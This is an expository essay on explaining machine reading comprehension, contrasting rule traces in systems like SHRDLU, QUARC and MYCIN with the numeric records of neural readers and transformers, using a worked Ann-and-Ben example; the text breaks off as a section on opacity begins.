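# Explaining machine reading: rule traces, neural networks, and entity-and-relation accounts

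## Machine reading and what counts as explaining it

Machine reading is the task of answering questions about a passage using the information in it. It belongs to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Early machine reading programs date from the 1970s and followed rules written by people. Neural networks displaced them in the 2010s. A neural network computes its answers by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and the settings for that arithmetic come from training on many examples rather than from a programmer. Machine reading systems are usually called readers, however they are built. Today's readers are mostly general language models, which are very large neural networks trained to continue text of every kind. A user supplies the passage and the question together, and the model writes an answer.

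High test scores do not show how neural reading systems arrive at their answers. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) noted that these systems had begun to match or exceed human scores on standard tests but still made "basic, sometimes baffling mistakes". People who rely on these systems therefore have reason to ask for an explanation as well as an answer.

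### The task

Three short sentences are enough to show the parts of the problem:

> Ann lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. He keeps a cat.

Question A is "Who lives in Rome?" Question B is "In which city does the cat's owner live?" The answers are Ben and Rome.

*Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (Onishi, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, distinguishes three forms these answers can take in a test. In multiple choice, the reader picks from a list, here perhaps "Ann" and "Ben", and the score is the share of questions it gets right. In span prediction, the reader marks a stretch of the passage by its first and last word. The stretch must be in the right place as well as have the right wording. In Onishi's example, the name COVID-19 occurs twice in the passage, and only the second occurrence is the answer. Span tests often give partial credit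 through the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the marked words that belong to the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the reader marked. A reader that marks "Ben lives" for question A has P = 1/2 and R = 1, so it scores 2/3. In free-form answering, the reader writes the answer in its own words. This form is the most natural for a language model and the hardest to score, since "Ben", "Ben does" and "the man with the cat" are all correct.

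The format of the questions limits what a test can measure. Dunietz and colleagues point out that span prediction rules out questions about events or entities that a reader has to infer, because the passage contains no words to mark as the answer. They also note that a list of choices gives hints. If the list for question A contains only Ann and Ben, blind guessing is right half the time.

Reading also differs from question answering in general, where a system may search the web or consult a database. Onishi separates the two because a large enough collection of text will probably contain a sentence that almost repeats the question, so a system can find the answer by matching strings of words. A short passage offers only one phrasing, which may not match the question closely. A system may still have learned the answer elsewhere, so early researchers often used fictional stories, and Ann and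 Ben are invented for the same reason.

### Entities, relations and the insides of a network

An entity is a person, place, object or other thing that the text refers to, whatever words it uses. The entities here are Ann, Ben, Paris, Rome and the cat. A relation is a connection between entities according to the text, as in lives_in(Ben, Rome). The same fact written in the order subject, relation, object is a triple: (Ben, lives_in, Rome). A predicate is what the text attributes to one entity, such as "lives in Rome". It can be seen as a sentence with a gap, so answering question A means finding the entity that fills the gap in "___ lives in Rome".

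Coreference occurs when two expressions refer to the same entity, as "Ben" and "He" do. Question B requires the reader to recognize this, while Question A does not, because one sentence contains everything needed to answer it. To find "the cat's owner", the reader turns to the third sentence, which yields keeps(He, cat), and must treat keeping a cat as owning one. The second sentence yields lives_in(Ben, Rome). These two relations share no entity until the reader identifies "He" with Ben, which links the cat to Ben and Ben to Rome. This identification relies on knowledge from outside the three sentences, that Ben is usually a man's name and Ann a woman's. Dunietz and colleagues allow for such knowledge by defining the content of a passage as the information it expresses, implies or relies on.

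Tests often include questions that require a reader to combine facts in this way. *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) gives the example of a question about the birth date of a wrestler's father. One sentence identifies the father, referring to the wrestler as "he", and another gives the father's date of birth.

A hidden vector is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for a word in its context, so "He" in this passage gets a different vector from "He" in another. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from hidden vectors, such as whether "He" refers to Ann or to Ben. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be recovered from the vectors, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

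An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its internal variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as giving the output for one input, the base, with chosen internal variables set to the values they would have on another input, the source. If a researcher suspects that a vector carries Ben's city, the base could be the passage above with question B, and the source the same text with Oslo in place of Rome. The suspicion gains support if copying that vector from the source run into the base run changes the answer from Rome to Oslo.

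### Onishi's argument

Onishi's thesis ends its historical survey with a paragraph that contrasts the two kinds of reader in three claims.

When a program reads by applying rules that a researcher designed, the sequence of rules it applied explains how it understood the text. One rule would be enough to answer question A: if the question has the form "Who lives in Y?" and the passage contains "X lives in Y", return X. The program's record would show that the rule matched with X = Ben and Y = Rome and returned Ben. An ordered record of this kind, from passage to answer, is called a trace.

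According to Onishi, neural networks offer no equivalent. A typical unit computes y = f(Wx + b). It multiplies a vector x by a table of learned numbers W, adds another learned vector b, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function f. A network applies many such transformations in sequence, but none corresponds explicitly to a rule of grammar or meaning, so the sequence does not sufficiently explain how the network understood the text.

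Finally, Onishi proposes that entities and their relations "can be a key to explainability". Onishi chose them because people already use them to represent what sentences mean, most visibly in knowledge bases, which are databases of such facts. The thesis supports this idea with experiments on small neural readers, whose hidden vectors appeared to combine a predicate with an entity.

These claims are not equally secure. The claim about rules is nearly true by construction, since the trace lists the rules the program executed, and Onishi calls such systems only "relatively explainable". The claim about networks concerns individual transformations. Even if it is true, many transformations together could do something a person could name, such as linking "He" to Ben, and the proposal about entities and relations depends on that possibility. Whether networks work this way is an empirical question.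 Anyone can write triples for the passage about Ann and Ben without examining a network, so the triples by themselves are not evidence about what a network does.

### Three senses of "explanation"

A successful explanation might provide a readable account of what the system took from the text. Dunietz and colleagues describe the human counterpart, a "record of understanding", in which trained annotators write in plain English where the things in a story are, in what order events happen, and what causes or motivates them. For a dog that runs in from the rain, the record includes the dog's preference for staying dry. Dunietz and colleagues intend the record as a standard for evaluating machines. A machine reader's own list of triples would be a similar but less detailed record.

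An explanation could also be a faithful account of the steps that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process) from plausibility (how convincing people find it), and an explanation can have either without the other.

The word can also mean a justification that the answer is right. For question A, that is the sentence "Ben lives in Rome."

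Suppose a system misreads the passage in Question A, prints lives_in(Ann, Rome) and answers "Ann". The printed fact is a readable account of what the system took from the text, but the passage contradicts it, so it does not justify the answer. It also leaves out the steps by which the system got from the words to the mistaken fact.

A crude reader that always returns the last person named in the passage would correctly answer "Ben". A log entry reading "last person named: Ben" is faithful, but it gives no reason to believe the answer because it contains nothing about who lives where. If a programmer adds a second component that finds a sentence containing both the answer and the place in the question, the output becomes "Ben", with "Ben lives in Rome" as support. That sentence justifies the answer but does not describe how the crude reader produced it, since the reader did not use Rome to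 choose "Ben".

A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic is as faithful as a record can be, but no person can read it. Onishi's complaint about networks is therefore about readability, while the remedy has to be both readable and faithful. Triples are easy to read, but it is hard to show that they describe the arithmetic.

Real machine readers have taken shortcuts similar to the crude one. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested a neural reader of the time on Who-did-What, a set of news questions from Onishi and colleagues in which the reader must choose the person whose name is missing from a sentence. It got 67.0% right with the passages and questions intact, 52.2% with real passages and random questions, and 41.8% with real questions and gibberish passages. Random choice gets about 32%. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the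 model had memorised attributes of particular people. Whatever the cause, it could get much of its score without matching question to passage.

Language models can also reach a right answer from memory, because they retain a great deal from training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer from retrieved documents and cite them. A model asked for the capital of Germany, and given a document that contains the answer, may write "Berlin" and cite the document. The output is the same whether the model used the document or produced the answer from memory and then found a document to match. In the paper, a citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. Up to 57% of citations in the experiment were unfaithful. A model cannot remember where an invented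 Ben lives, so question A rules out an answer from memory, but it does not rule out the crude reader's method.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also argue that measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided. Another common measure, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) classes under plausibility, compares the words a model highlights with those a person would pick. The crude reader with its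 added component would do very well on this measure.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any readable explanation will be strictly faithful, since it approximates the model's process and so loses information. They propose judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem", in which indirect tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

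Some philosophers would say this effort is misplaced. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) hold that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. They are writing about ethically loaded decisions, such as a patient's place in the queue for a kidney. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals judge, for example, reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what really moved the trial judge.

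The argument has some force when applied to reading, since a person who only wants the answer to question A can check one sentence. But Wallat and colleagues have in mind legal and medical documents, where checking the support may itself require a close understanding of the text. A justification also covers only one answer at a time. The crude reader's support for "Ben" was sound, but it would also answer "Ben" to "Who lives in Paris?" Babic and colleagues also ask for reliability, and the crude reader would fail that test, but only once somebody had tried it on other questions. A faithful account of its steps would have revealed the flaw on the first question.

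## How rule-based readers produced a trace, and what the trace left unexplained

From about 1970 to 2000, many programs that dealt with the meaning of English text followed hand-written rules. Some kept a record of their steps, and a few could answer questions about that record. SHRDLU handled dialogue about a table of toy blocks, QUALM answered questions about short stories, and QUARC took reading tests written for schoolchildren. MYCIN, a medical program, gave the fullest explanations of the period, and much of the best criticism of rule traces came from work on it.

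### SHRDLU and its goals

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU for his doctorate at MIT. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved simulated blocks and pyramids on a screen, answered questions about them and stored new facts. It turned each sentence into explicit steps and could explain some of them afterwards. It was not quite a machine reader, because most of its information came from a built-in description of the scene rather than from a passage.

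*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes a program made up of a parser with a large grammar of English, routines that interpret words and phrases, and a deductive system that searches the facts and plans actions. The facts are stored as relations, such as SUPPORT B1 B2 for "block B1 supports pyramid B2". The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" becomes a short program of five goals. Three are used to find an object that is a block, is red and has equal sides. Another is used to find a pyramid, and the last to check that the block supports it. The system tries the goals in order, and when one fails, it goes back to the last object it chose and tries a different one.

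The same method would answer question A about Ann and Ben ("Who lives in Rome?") if SHRDLU had the vocabulary. The question would become two goals, that X is a person and that X lives in Rome. With X = Ann the second goal fails, so the program backs up, tries X = Ben and succeeds.

SHRDLU runs parsing, interpretation and deduction together. In one of Winograd's examples, a person tells it to "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." The parser first groups "the blue pyramid on the block" as one phrase. The interpreting routines immediately search the scene for such a pyramid and find none, so the parser goes back and tries "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.

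Actions also work by goals, and a goal can set further goals. Suppose the robot hand is holding B2 when a person asks it to grasp B1. The program for grasping finds the hand full, so it has to get rid of B2 first. When the hand finally starts to move, the unfinished goals form a stack:

```
grasp B1
  get rid of B2
    put B2 on the table
      put B2 at a free spot
        move the hand to that spot
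```

To answer a "why" question, SHRDLU finds the goal that called for the action. For example, it put B2 on the table to get rid of it, and got rid of B2 to grasp B1. To answer a "how" question, it lists the goals directly below the action. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user asks why SHRDLU picked up a green pyramid and then asks "why" four more times. The first four answers give successively higher goals: getting rid of the pyramid, clearing the red cube beneath it, moving that cube, and building a stack. The last answer is that the user asked for the stack. SHRDLU also uses its record of events to catch false premises. When the user asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies that it cannot explain an event that did not happen.

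These explanations are faithful, since the goals SHRDLU cites are the ones that drove its actions. But they concern what the program did with the blocks, and the user of a machine reader usually wants to know how it interpreted the text. SHRDLU explains much less about that. It can report that it took "it" to mean a particular block, but a person would have to read the code to find out why it chose that block. Winograd describes the program as open to questions about its reasoning only "to a limited extent", and notes that it cannot inspect the details of its own programs. In a 1991 interview, he added that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, and that a question outside it had only some chance of being answered.

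### QUALM and the story readers at Yale

QUALM, which Wendy Lehnert developed at Yale in the late 1970s, answered questions about passages. It worked with programs that read stories. One of these, SAM, relied on scripts, which are lists of the events that normally make up a familiar situation. The restaurant script, for example, has a customer enter, order, eat, pay and leave. Given the story "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lasagne. He paid and left", SAM matches the sentences to the script and fills in the events that the story skips, including the meal.

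QUALM translates a question into the same notation that SAM uses for the story and assigns it to one of thirteen categories. Onishi notes that Lehnert based these categories on the way people classify questions. The category determines where QUALM looks for the answer. "Did John eat?" asks for verification, so QUALM looks for a matching event. "What did John eat?", like "Who lives in Rome?", asks it to complete a concept, so it looks for an event that matches except for the missing part. A "why" question may ask for a cause or for a person's goal, and QUALM has to determine which before it searches.

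A trace for "What did John eat?" would show that the program took John's order of lasagne from the story and used the script to assume that he ate what he ordered. A person checking the answer could then see that the story never mentions John eating, and judge whether the assumption is safe.

The trace cannot go further than the script, which records that customers eat after they order but not that they are hungry. Another Yale program, PAM, interpreted stories through the characters' goals and plans, so it could connect hunger with a trip to a restaurant even where no script listed the steps. Somebody still had to write down the goals and plans, and both programs read only stories about situations their programmers had prepared them for.

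### QUARC and the Hirschman test

By the late 1990s some researchers wanted readers that would accept any ordinary story. In 1999 *Deep Read*, by Hirschman, Light and colleagues, proposed testing such readers on existing children's material. The team bought remedial reading exercises for American grades 3 to 6, each a simulated news story followed by five questions, one each for who, what, when, where and why. They used 60 stories for development and kept another 60 unseen for testing.

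A system taking this test picks the sentence that best answers the question and does not have to extract the answer itself. For the main score, a person listed the acceptable sentences for each question, and the system earned a point if its choice was on the list. The highest possible score was 89%, because 11% of the test questions had no acceptable sentence. One story, for example, has a sentence about the Library of Congress being built for all the people, and a later one with the words "it was our national library". Neither is acceptable for a question about the national library's name, because the first contains the name but does not answer the question, and the second refers to the library only as "it".

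Ellen Riloff and Michael Thelen wrote QUARC to answer reading comprehension questions and described it in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests* (2000). QUARC has a separate set of rules for each question word. Each rule awards points to sentences with a certain feature: 3 for a clue, 4 for a good clue, 6 for one they were confident in, and 20 for what they called a slam dunk. The rules for "where" reward place names and prepositions such as "in". The rules for "why" reward words such as "because" and sentences next to the ones that best match the question. QUARC returns the sentence with the highest total.

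Most of the rule sets also count shared words. QUARC drops very common words, reduces the rest to their roots so that "lives" matches "live", and gives 6 points for a shared verb and 3 for any other shared word. It has four rules for "who" questions. Here is the complete trace for question A, assuming that QUARC's word lists include Ann and Ben as people's names and leave out pronouns.

| Rule for "who" questions | Ann lives in Paris. | Ben lives in Rome. | He keeps a cat. |
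|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Words shared with the question (verb 6, other words 3) | 6 (live) | 9 (live, Rome) | 0 |
| 2. The question has no person's name and the sentence has one (6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. The question has no person's name and the sentence has the word "name" (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The sentence has a person's name or another word for a human (4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **19** | **0** |

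QUARC returns "Ben lives in Rome", which is correct. The table shows that Ann's sentence came close, with a score of 16, and that the whole difference comes from the word "Rome". A person can also use the trace to predict mistakes. "Who does not live in Rome?" produces the same table, because none of the rules for "who" checks for "not", so QUARC would give the same answer.

Pronouns cause a different failure. Question B can be reworded as "Where does the cat's owner live?", a form that QUARC's rules cover. The sentences about Ann and Ben both share "live" with the question, and both contain "in" and a city. If QUARC's list of places treats the two cities alike, the sentences tie, and QUARC chooses the earlier one, which is about Ann. It has no rule that connects the cat to "He", or "He" to Ben.

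QUARC found an acceptable sentence for about 40% of the test questions. It did best on "when" questions, at 55%, and worst on "what" and "why" questions, at 28% each. Deep Read, Hirschman and colleagues' own system, scored between 30% and 40%, depending on which components they switched on. The stories average 20 sentences, so picking a sentence at random would score 4 or 5%.

At its core, Deep Read compares bags of words, although surveys often list it among the rule-based systems, as Onishi does. It treats the question and each sentence as unordered sets of words and picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question. It breaks ties by preferring the sentence that matches on longer words, then the one that comes earlier. Hirschman and colleagues added some linguistic processing. For example, a name finder adds a "person" marker to the bag of any sentence that names someone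 and to that of every "who" question. Another component replaces "he" with the nearest person named before it, which happens to be right for Ben and his cat.

A bag of words discards word order, so "Ann thanked Ben" and "Ben thanked Ann" give identical bags. Deep Read therefore cannot use them to decide who thanked Ann. QUARC cannot decide either, because its rules award points for the words, verb and names, which are the same in both sentences. QUARC has rules in a way that Deep Read does not, but they add very little understanding on a question like this.

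Light and others complained in a later analysis that overall scores show little about where such systems go wrong. They also found that even when a system identifies the type of answer perfectly, a good deal of ambiguity remains, because a sentence often contains several items of the same type. For example, if a system knows that question A asks for a person, Ann and Ben are both still possible answers.

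QUARC's trace showed how it reached each answer, but most of the answers were wrong. A readable trace helps a person find the mistakes, but it does not make the program read better.

### Why people can read a rule trace

QUARC's trace consists of separate steps. A rule either applies to a sentence or doesn't, and if it applies, it adds a whole number to the sentence's total. A person can consider rule 2 without thinking about rule 4.

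Each step also has a meaning that its author gave it. Riloff and Thelen wrote rule 2 because they expected the answer to a "who" question to be a name, and they described it in those terms, so nobody has to guess its purpose from thousands of examples.

Most importantly, a person can remove or change a step and work out the result by hand. Without rule 2, the totals for question A fall to 10, 13 and 0, and Ben's sentence still wins. If shared words other than verbs earn nothing, Ann and Ben tie at 16, and QUARC returns Ann's sentence because it comes first. Running the program would confirm these predictions, which is a good reason to call the trace faithful. In the trace, Ben's sentence wins because of the word "Rome", and anyone can check whether the win depends on that word.

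A person can predict in this way how a change will affect one answer, but the effect on a whole test is much harder to foresee, even for a simple system. Hirschman and colleagues reasoned that very common words such as "the" and "of" would only blur the comparison between question and sentence, but removing them seemed to lower performance slightly. Correcting all the name finder's errors by hand gained little by itself, but it allowed some other components to make small contributions they had not made before. Correct labels for every pronoun and other reference raised the score for recovering the words of the answer but did not improve the score for choosing the right sentence.

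Predictions are also easier when rules are independent. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) gave up tables of rules and wrote SHRDLU's knowledge as procedures that could call one another. He hoped to combine the flexibility of a programming language with the clarity of simple rules. That flexibility lets SHRDLU correct its parse when a pyramid is missing. It also means that a change to one procedure can affect every procedure that calls it, so the effects of editing SHRDLU are harder to predict than those of deleting a line from QUARC.

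### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN took the explanation of rules further than any of these readers, though it was not a reader itself. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed it at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It asked the doctor questions and accepted short typed replies, so it never had to interpret a passage.

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One states that if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then the organism is Bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify one and tried to establish their conditions. A condition might require further rules, and if no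 rule could settle it, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

At that point the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN would then display the rule it was working on in English, with the conditions it had already established and the one it was asking about. Another WHY moved up to the rule that depended on this result, and so on towards the original goal. HOW traced the reasoning in the other direction, showing which rules had led to a conclusion, and the doctor could ask HOW again about any of their conditions. After the consultation the doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a different conclusion.

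The two commands follow the goals in the same directions as the "why" and "how" questions in SHRDLU, but they cover more. SHRDLU's stack contained only its dealings with the blocks, whereas nearly all of MYCIN's medical reasoning went through its rules and could therefore be inspected. All the rules also had the same simple structure, so MYCIN could produce the English version from the rule it actually ran. Nobody had to write a separate explanation, which might have stopped matching the program.

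### Reasons that the rules leave out

William Clancey worked on a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the rules did not contain enough to teach from. He analysed the problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). His best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A student who asks MYCIN for the reason can get only the rule itself. MYCIN has no information about the actual reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. A doctor who knows this can also see when it might be right to break the rule, for instance if the child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work, but the rule does not include that information.

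Clancey found that even the order of a rule's conditions could have a reason that the trace did not show. One rule about meningitis requires the patient to be an adult and an alcoholic. The age condition comes earlier, and its purpose is to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. In the trace it looks like any other medical requirement, so a student could easily conclude that age bears directly on the diagnosis.

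Rule-based readers have the same problem, and Winograd had described a case of it ten years before. SHRDLU's pronoun rules give priority to certain candidates, such as the subject of the previous sentence. Winograd explains that this often works because people tend to keep talking about the same thing, but the program contains only the rule, not the reason for it. He imagines someone saying "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" means the table, since people don't repair bottles. If the speaker has asked for the furniture polish, "it" means the bottle, and the table needs cleaning. People can tell the difference by working out what the speaker is trying to do. A fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases, and its trace would show only that the rule was applied.

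The omissions in these examples do not make rule traces unfaithful. MYCIN's trace leaves out tooth staining because the program did not use it, and an explanation that mentioned it would have misdescribed how MYCIN reached its advice. Supplying the missing reasons honestly requires building a program that uses them.

William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) could explain the steps of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Swartout wrote down medical facts and general principles of treatment, and XPLAIN constructed the advice program from them. One fact was that too much calcium in the blood makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. One principle was to check for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and to lower the dose if it is present. From these, XPLAIN constructed a step that asks for the patient's calcium level. It kept a record of how it had constructed each step,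 so when a doctor asked why the program asked about calcium, XPLAIN could explain that too much calcium makes digitalis more dangerous.

Clancey began NEOMYCIN with Reed Letsinger in the early 1980s to improve on MYCIN's explanations. It separates facts about diseases from the strategy for diagnosing them. The strategy has its own rules, which determine, for example, when to ask a general question and when to pursue a particular disease. NEOMYCIN can therefore explain the strategy behind a question it asks, whereas MYCIN could show only the order in which a rule's conditions were listed.

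Both repairs extend the explanation further back, but it still has to stop somewhere. XPLAIN can justify a question about calcium by a fact about the heart, but it has to take that fact as given. Similarly, SHRDLU's explanations end with the user's request. Whether this matters depends on the person asking. A cardiologist may need only the fact about the heart, while a student may want to know the mechanism behind it.

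### Names and numbers

Drew McDermott raised a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers give their procedures ambitious English names, then they and their readers credit the program with whatever the names suggest. Calling a procedure UNDERSTAND does not make it understand anything. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether its programmer could still persuade anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

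Much of a trace's readability comes from the names given to the program's symbols. In footnotes to his 1973 account of SHRDLU, for example, Winograd mentions that he replaced some of the program's original symbols with more understandable ones for publication. The changes made the published version easier to follow, but the program did the same thing under either set of names.

QUARC's rule 2 passes McDermott's test, with some loss. If its category is renamed from "person's name" to G0034, one can still look up what it does, which is to check the words of a sentence against a list. The new name makes it easier to notice how that differs from recognizing a person. If the list of first names includes Florence, the question "Who lives in Florence?" appears to contain a person's name, so rule 2 awards no points to any sentence. The trace would record this correctly, but a user who trusted the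 label would struggle to understand why a question about a city had stopped the rule from looking for a name.

The numbers are harder to defend than the names. Riloff and Thelen said they chose QUARC's point values by intuition. The values worked well enough in practice, but nothing in the program justifies making a shared verb worth exactly twice as much as another shared word. Changing the value of a verb can change the answer. Suppose a story contains "Ann studied the history of Rome" and "A baker lives in Rome", and the question is again "Who lives in Rome?" Ann's sentence gets 3 points for "Rome", 6 for containing a name when the question has none, and 4 for mentioning a person. The baker's gets 6 for "live", 3 for "Rome", and 4 for a word that refers to a human. Both total 13. If verbs were worth 7 points, the baker's sentence would win, and if they were worth 5, Ann's would. The trace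 shows every step of this calculation but includes no justification for the values used.

One could choose the values that give the most correct answers on the development stories. That would justify them statistically over the whole collection, but it would not explain why the verb should outweigh the name in this particular story. MYCIN's certainty of 0.7 has a similar weakness, because it came from experts' judgement and the program has no record of what they based it on.

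### When there are too many rules

QUARC's rules for "who" questions fit in a small table. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, had 6,200 rules by the time Soloway, Bachant and Jensen described it in 1987, and about half of them changed every year. XCON did not read passages, but it shows how many rules a large, changing subject can require and how often they may need revision.

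The record of a single run might still be manageable, because it includes only the rules that applied, but the effect of a change becomes harder to predict. When a programmer deletes a rule, another one that it used to pre-empt may apply instead and create the conditions for several more. To foresee this, the programmer has to know about rules that do not appear in the trace. Each rule remains as easy to read as before, but people have to run the program to find out how the rules behave together.

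Dividing the rules into stages or tasks lets a person ignore most of them at any one time. NEOMYCIN's separate strategy has this advantage, and Digital's engineers reorganized XCON along similar lines. But the divisions only help if rules in different groups seldom affect each other, which is difficult to arrange for ordinary language. Choosing what "it" refers to in the sentence about the Coke bottle takes grammar, knowledge of tables and bottles, and a guess at the speaker's purpose. Large rule sets are a problem whatever their origin, including those that researchers later extracted from neural models.

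## What a neural network does to a passage, and why the record does not explain the answer

A neural reader also leaves a record of its steps, but the record is made of numbers. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) describes a reader whose design is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Later researchers called it the Stanford Reader, and Onishi analysed it along with other readers.

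### The Stanford Reader

Chen and colleagues trained the reader on articles from the news site CNN. Each question is a sentence summarizing part of an article, with one name missing, and the reader picks the missing name from those in the article. The dataset uses an arbitrary marker such as "@entity4" in place of every name, so that a system cannot answer from what it already knows about a person.

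The reader first looks up a vector of 100 numbers for each word, so every occurrence of "lives" starts with the same vector. A recurrent network then goes through the passage from left to right. At each word it combines the word's vector with the network's result for the previous word, so the result for "Rome" also depends on "Ben lives in". A second recurrent network goes from right to left. Joining the two results at position t gives the hidden vector h_t, which therefore depends on the whole passage. Another pair of networks processes the question in the same way, and their final results form a single question vector, h_q.

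Three more lines produce the answer. They appear here roughly in the notation of Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*:

```
α_t    = softmax_t( h_t · W h_q )
o      = Σ_t α_t h_t
answer = the candidate a with the largest e(a) · o
```

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding up the products. The first line uses W, a table of learned numbers, to score how well each position's hidden vector fits the question. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials. The results are the attention weights, α_t, which are positive and add up to 1. The second line uses these weights to average the hidden vectors into one vector, o. The third line compares o with a learned vector e(a) for each candidate answer.

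### Question A in numbers

A toy version with two numbers per vector can answer question A, "Who lives in Rome?" Its numbers are invented, and its recurrent network is simpler than the real reader's. If a word has the vector (x, y), the forward network computes 0.5x + y plus 0.4 times its result for the previous word. The backward network computes x − 0.5y plus 0.6 times its result for the following word. Both networks replace results above 1 with 1 and results below −1 with −1. The same two networks process the question.

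"Who" has the vector (0.4, −0.2), and the other question words have the vectors in the table below. Reading the question forward gives 0.00, 0.60, 0.54 and 1.00. Reading it backward from "Rome" gives 0.20, 0.22, −0.67 and 0.10. The last numbers of the two runs form the vector h_q = (1.00, 0.10). W has the rows (1, 2) and (−2, 5), so W h_q = (1.2, −1.5).

| Word | Word vector | h_t | Score | α_t |
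|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.10, 0.39) | −0.465 | 0.026 |
| lives | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.52) | 1.548 | 0.193 |
| in | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.56, 0.47) | −0.033 | 0.040 |
| Paris | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.00, 0.62) | 0.270 | 0.054 |
| Ben | (0.4, −0.4) | (0.20, 0.20) | −0.060 | 0.039 |
| lives | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.68, −0.66) | 1.806 | 0.250 |
| in | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.57, 0.23) | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| Rome | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.00, 0.22) | 0.870 | 0.098 |
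| He | (0.2, −0.6) | (−0.10, 0.03) | −0.165 | 0.035 |
| keeps | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0.06, −0.79) | 1.257 | 0.144 |
| a | (0.0, 0.2) | (0.22, 0.02) | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| cat | (−0.2, −0.8) | (−0.81, 0.20) | −1.272 | 0.012 |

The weighted average is o = (0.52, −0.27). With e(Ann) = (0.3, 0.9) and e(Ben) = (0.7, −0.2), Ann scores −0.09 and Ben scores 0.42, so the toy reader answers "Ben".

This record is complete, and anyone with a calculator can check it, but it doesn't give a reason for the answer. QUARC's table for the same question shows that the word "Rome" made the difference. Here the largest attention weight, 0.250, is on "lives" in Ben's sentence. That doesn't show that the reader found the right sentence, because the toy network hardly distinguishes Rome from Paris. If the question is "Who lives in Paris?", h_q becomes (1.00, 0.16), the largest weight stays on the same word, and the answer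 is again "Ben", by 0.42 to −0.02.

With so few numbers, a patient person can find the cause. Each city pushes the question's forward result above 1, so the cut-off makes the two forward results identical. Only the backward results still differ, and only slightly. Nobody could trace the real reader this way by hand. An average CNN passage has 762 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and each gets a hidden vector of 128 numbers, or about 97,500 numbers for the passage. Computing an answer takes roughly 49 million multiplications, nearly all of them in the recurrent networks.

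### What a transformer changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have no recurrent network. Every token has a vector from the start, and a stack of layers repeatedly adds to it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a further block of arithmetic that works on each position separately. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, write what one head adds at the last position as:

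```
o_h = Σ_p α_p W_O W_V x_p
```

Here x_p is the current vector at position p, and W_V and W_O are tables of learned numbers. Apart from these tables, the formula is the same weighted sum that the Stanford Reader uses. The Stanford Reader computes one such sum per question, while Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model that Kukreja and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head computes a sum at every position.

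The model has about 8 billion learned numbers and uses nearly all of them once for each token. Ann and Ben's passage and question A come to about 20 tokens, so the model does around 160 billion multiplications before it writes the first word of its answer. Each further token requires another 8 billion. A model that writes out its reasoning first may produce thousands of tokens, and an 8-billion-number model is small by 2026 standards.

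### Where the opacity comes from

Anyone with a network's files can inspect its numbers, but Onishi calls deep networks "notoriously difficult to interpret". Size explains only part of the difficulty, since a large program can be readable if its parts are well named.

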